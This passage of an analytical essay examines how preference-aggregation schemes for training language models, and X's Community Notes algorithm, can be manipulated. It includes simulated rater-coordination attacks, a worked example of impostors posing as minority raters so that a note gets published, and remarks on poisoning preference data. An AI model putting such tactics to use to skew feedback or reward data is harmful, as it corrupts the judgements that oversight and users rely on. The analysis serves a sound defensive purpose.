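Gârbacea's 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes that models adapt to each user, within safety limits that apply to everyone, instead of combining the groups' preferences. One option is to split the reward into a part that all users share and a part for the individual. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, adapted models did 15–30% better than unadapted ones.

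Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps minorities without harming the majority. That is plausible for length, tone or technical depth, where one person's response has little effect on anyone else. Personalisation also limits ordinary poisoning, because a user's false preferences mainly change the responses that user gets. But some requests, such as those for help harassing someone, affect other people. The shared limits have to cover these cases, and a developer who trains the limits on people's judgements again has to decide whose judgements count. Gârbacea also lists filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the risks of personalisation.

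### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, publishes only what people with opposing viewpoints both approve of. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The open-source algorithm models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+h_u+i_n+f_u\,g_n.$$

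Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $h_u$ is the user's generosity and $i_n$ is the helpfulness of the note. The numbers $f_u$ and $g_n$ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and accounts for part of a high rating.

X shows a note to everyone if its estimated helpfulness, $i_n$, is at least 0.4. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the note's estimated viewpoint, $g_n$, must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. They report too that the fitting procedure penalises large values of $\mu$, $h_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. A divided vote therefore tends to change a note's estimated viewpoint more than its estimated helpfulness.

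Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 0.8, 20 have a viewpoint of −0.8, all are equally generous ($h_u=0$), and $\mu$ is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from the real ratings. If everyone finds a note helpful, $i_n$ is 0.83, leaving aside the penalties. If only the majority finds it helpful, the average rating is still 0.8, but $i_n$ is 0.33 and X does not show the note. The result is the same if only the minority finds it helpful.

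A note therefore needs support from both sides to be published, so even the smaller side can block it. When the groups disagree about a note, readers usually don't see it. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

### Filtering by agreement in Community Notes

The viewpoint term allows for honest disagreement, but the programme also filters raters by agreement. *Contributor scores*, in the Community Notes documentation, describes a second round of scoring that includes only people with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. According to Truong and colleagues, at least two thirds of a person's ratings must match the algorithm's decisions. In September 2022 the programme also introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when someone's rating agrees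 with the final decision and falls when it does not. New members need a minimum score before they can write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how raters behaved after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the remaining minority raters moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial notes also made up a smaller share of the notes that minority raters rated, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

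These changes are consistent with minority raters starting to vote as they expected the majority to vote. They do not prove it, because the programme was growing quickly and relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. To account for new members, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared early users with people who joined after the change. The early users' viewpoints shifted significantly more, which makes it less likely that newcomers explain the whole pattern. If minority raters did change how they voted, a filter can suppress their opinions without removing anyone, because their ratings no longer record what they thought.

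Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. They fit the formula above, measure how much each person's ratings differ from its predictions, and set the person's weight to 1 divided by the average squared difference. Someone with a typical difference of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of someone with 0.3. A minority member who consistently dissents keeps a high weight because the viewpoint term already predicts the dissent. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the median error of predictions one week ahead by 28% and the average error by 6%.

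The method removes the reward for agreeing with the majority, but the test did not include attackers. An account that always votes along party lines is easy to predict, so it could get more weight than someone who judges every note on its merits.

### Manipulating Community Notes

Truong and colleagues ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Some of the raters were attackers who rated helpful notes with a certain viewpoint as unhelpful. The algorithm began to suppress more of the targeted notes when attackers made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, it published none of the helpful notes they targeted, and other notes were hardly affected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

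In a related test, attackers voted against every helpful note. The filter removed most of the attackers while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they changed the consensus the filter used as its standard, and the filter stopped working.

Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in the real data from June 2025 would be about 58,000 accounts. But a few users supply most of the ratings, so fewer accounts might have a similar effect if they were very active. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters have more one-sided political leanings. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) were no longer visible. This shows that a few raters have a large effect, but it is not evidence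 that they were manipulating the system, because some notes may simply have needed the extra ratings, whoever gave them.

An attacker can also pose as a member of the other side. In the example with 80 and 20 raters, the note that only the majority liked had a helpfulness of 0.33. If five of the 20 apparent minority members are impostors who rate this note as helpful, its helpfulness rises to about 0.46 and its viewpoint falls to 0.47, so X would show it. The impostors must first rate other notes as the minority does, like the patient attacker in the earlier proof. To join, they also need accounts at least six months old, with verified phone numbers and no recent rule violations.

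People have tried to coordinate votes at least once. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to vote against a note on one of the channel's own posts on X. Some of those subscribers may have sincerely thought the note was unhelpful.

The same uncertainty affects evidence from the ratings themselves. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that became visible and later disappeared. Leaving out the ratings of people with dissimilar viewpoints raised the estimated helpfulness of these notes the most. According to the paper, these raters may have stopped poor notes from staying visible, or they may have voted for ideological or coordinated reasons.

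### How the models compare

| Model | Must the groups be known? | Labels needed per person | When groups conflict | Who can join a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools of thought | No | An answer to every task | Gives only scores, so the collector decides | Anyone whose answers match |
| Partly subjective ratings | No, but item features must be | No minimum; about 7 on average in the test | Predicts the average and the spread, so the collector decides | It has no groups |
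| Jury learning | Yes, unless the developer picks individuals | Enough to predict that person's labels | Follows the jury | Anyone who reports the right characteristics |
| MaxMin-RLHF | No, but their number must be | Enough to show which reward model fits | Favours the worst-off group | Anyone whose choices match |
| Community Notes | No | At least 10 ratings for the second round | Shows no note | Anyone who rates as that side does |

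MaxMin-RLHF need not have many labels from each person to sort people into groups. In the 80/20 example, where a fifth of comparisons are divisive, 20 comparisons per person would be enough to place about 98% of people in the right group if both reward models were already accurate. Learning accurate reward models takes far more data, and a rare group may have too few labels in total for this, even if each member supplies many.

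Jury learning is the only one of these models that relies on what people say about themselves. Data collectors can check some of those statements, such as a person's age, but checking whether someone belongs to a religious or sexual minority would be intrusive. The models that infer groups from labels don't require such personal information but, as with Crowd-PrefRL, anyone who imitates a group's labels is counted as a member.

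The rule for resolving conflicts between groups determines how much an attacker gains by forming a group. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a few accounts can gain as much influence as a large majority. If influence is proportional to a group's size, an attacker needs many accounts, but a small minority also gets little influence. As a compromise, a developer could limit each group's influence to its share of a verified sample of the population, like the earlier limit on dissenters' total weight. Attackers who joined a real minority could still distort what the group appears to want, so its honest members would need a way to inspect the reward model trained to represent them.

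Requiring approval from both sides, as Community Notes does, makes it hard for one group to push a harmful response through. This rule suits cases where the model can safely give no answer. But a user who asks a medical question may be worse off without an answer, so attackers would have a reason to seek the power to block one.
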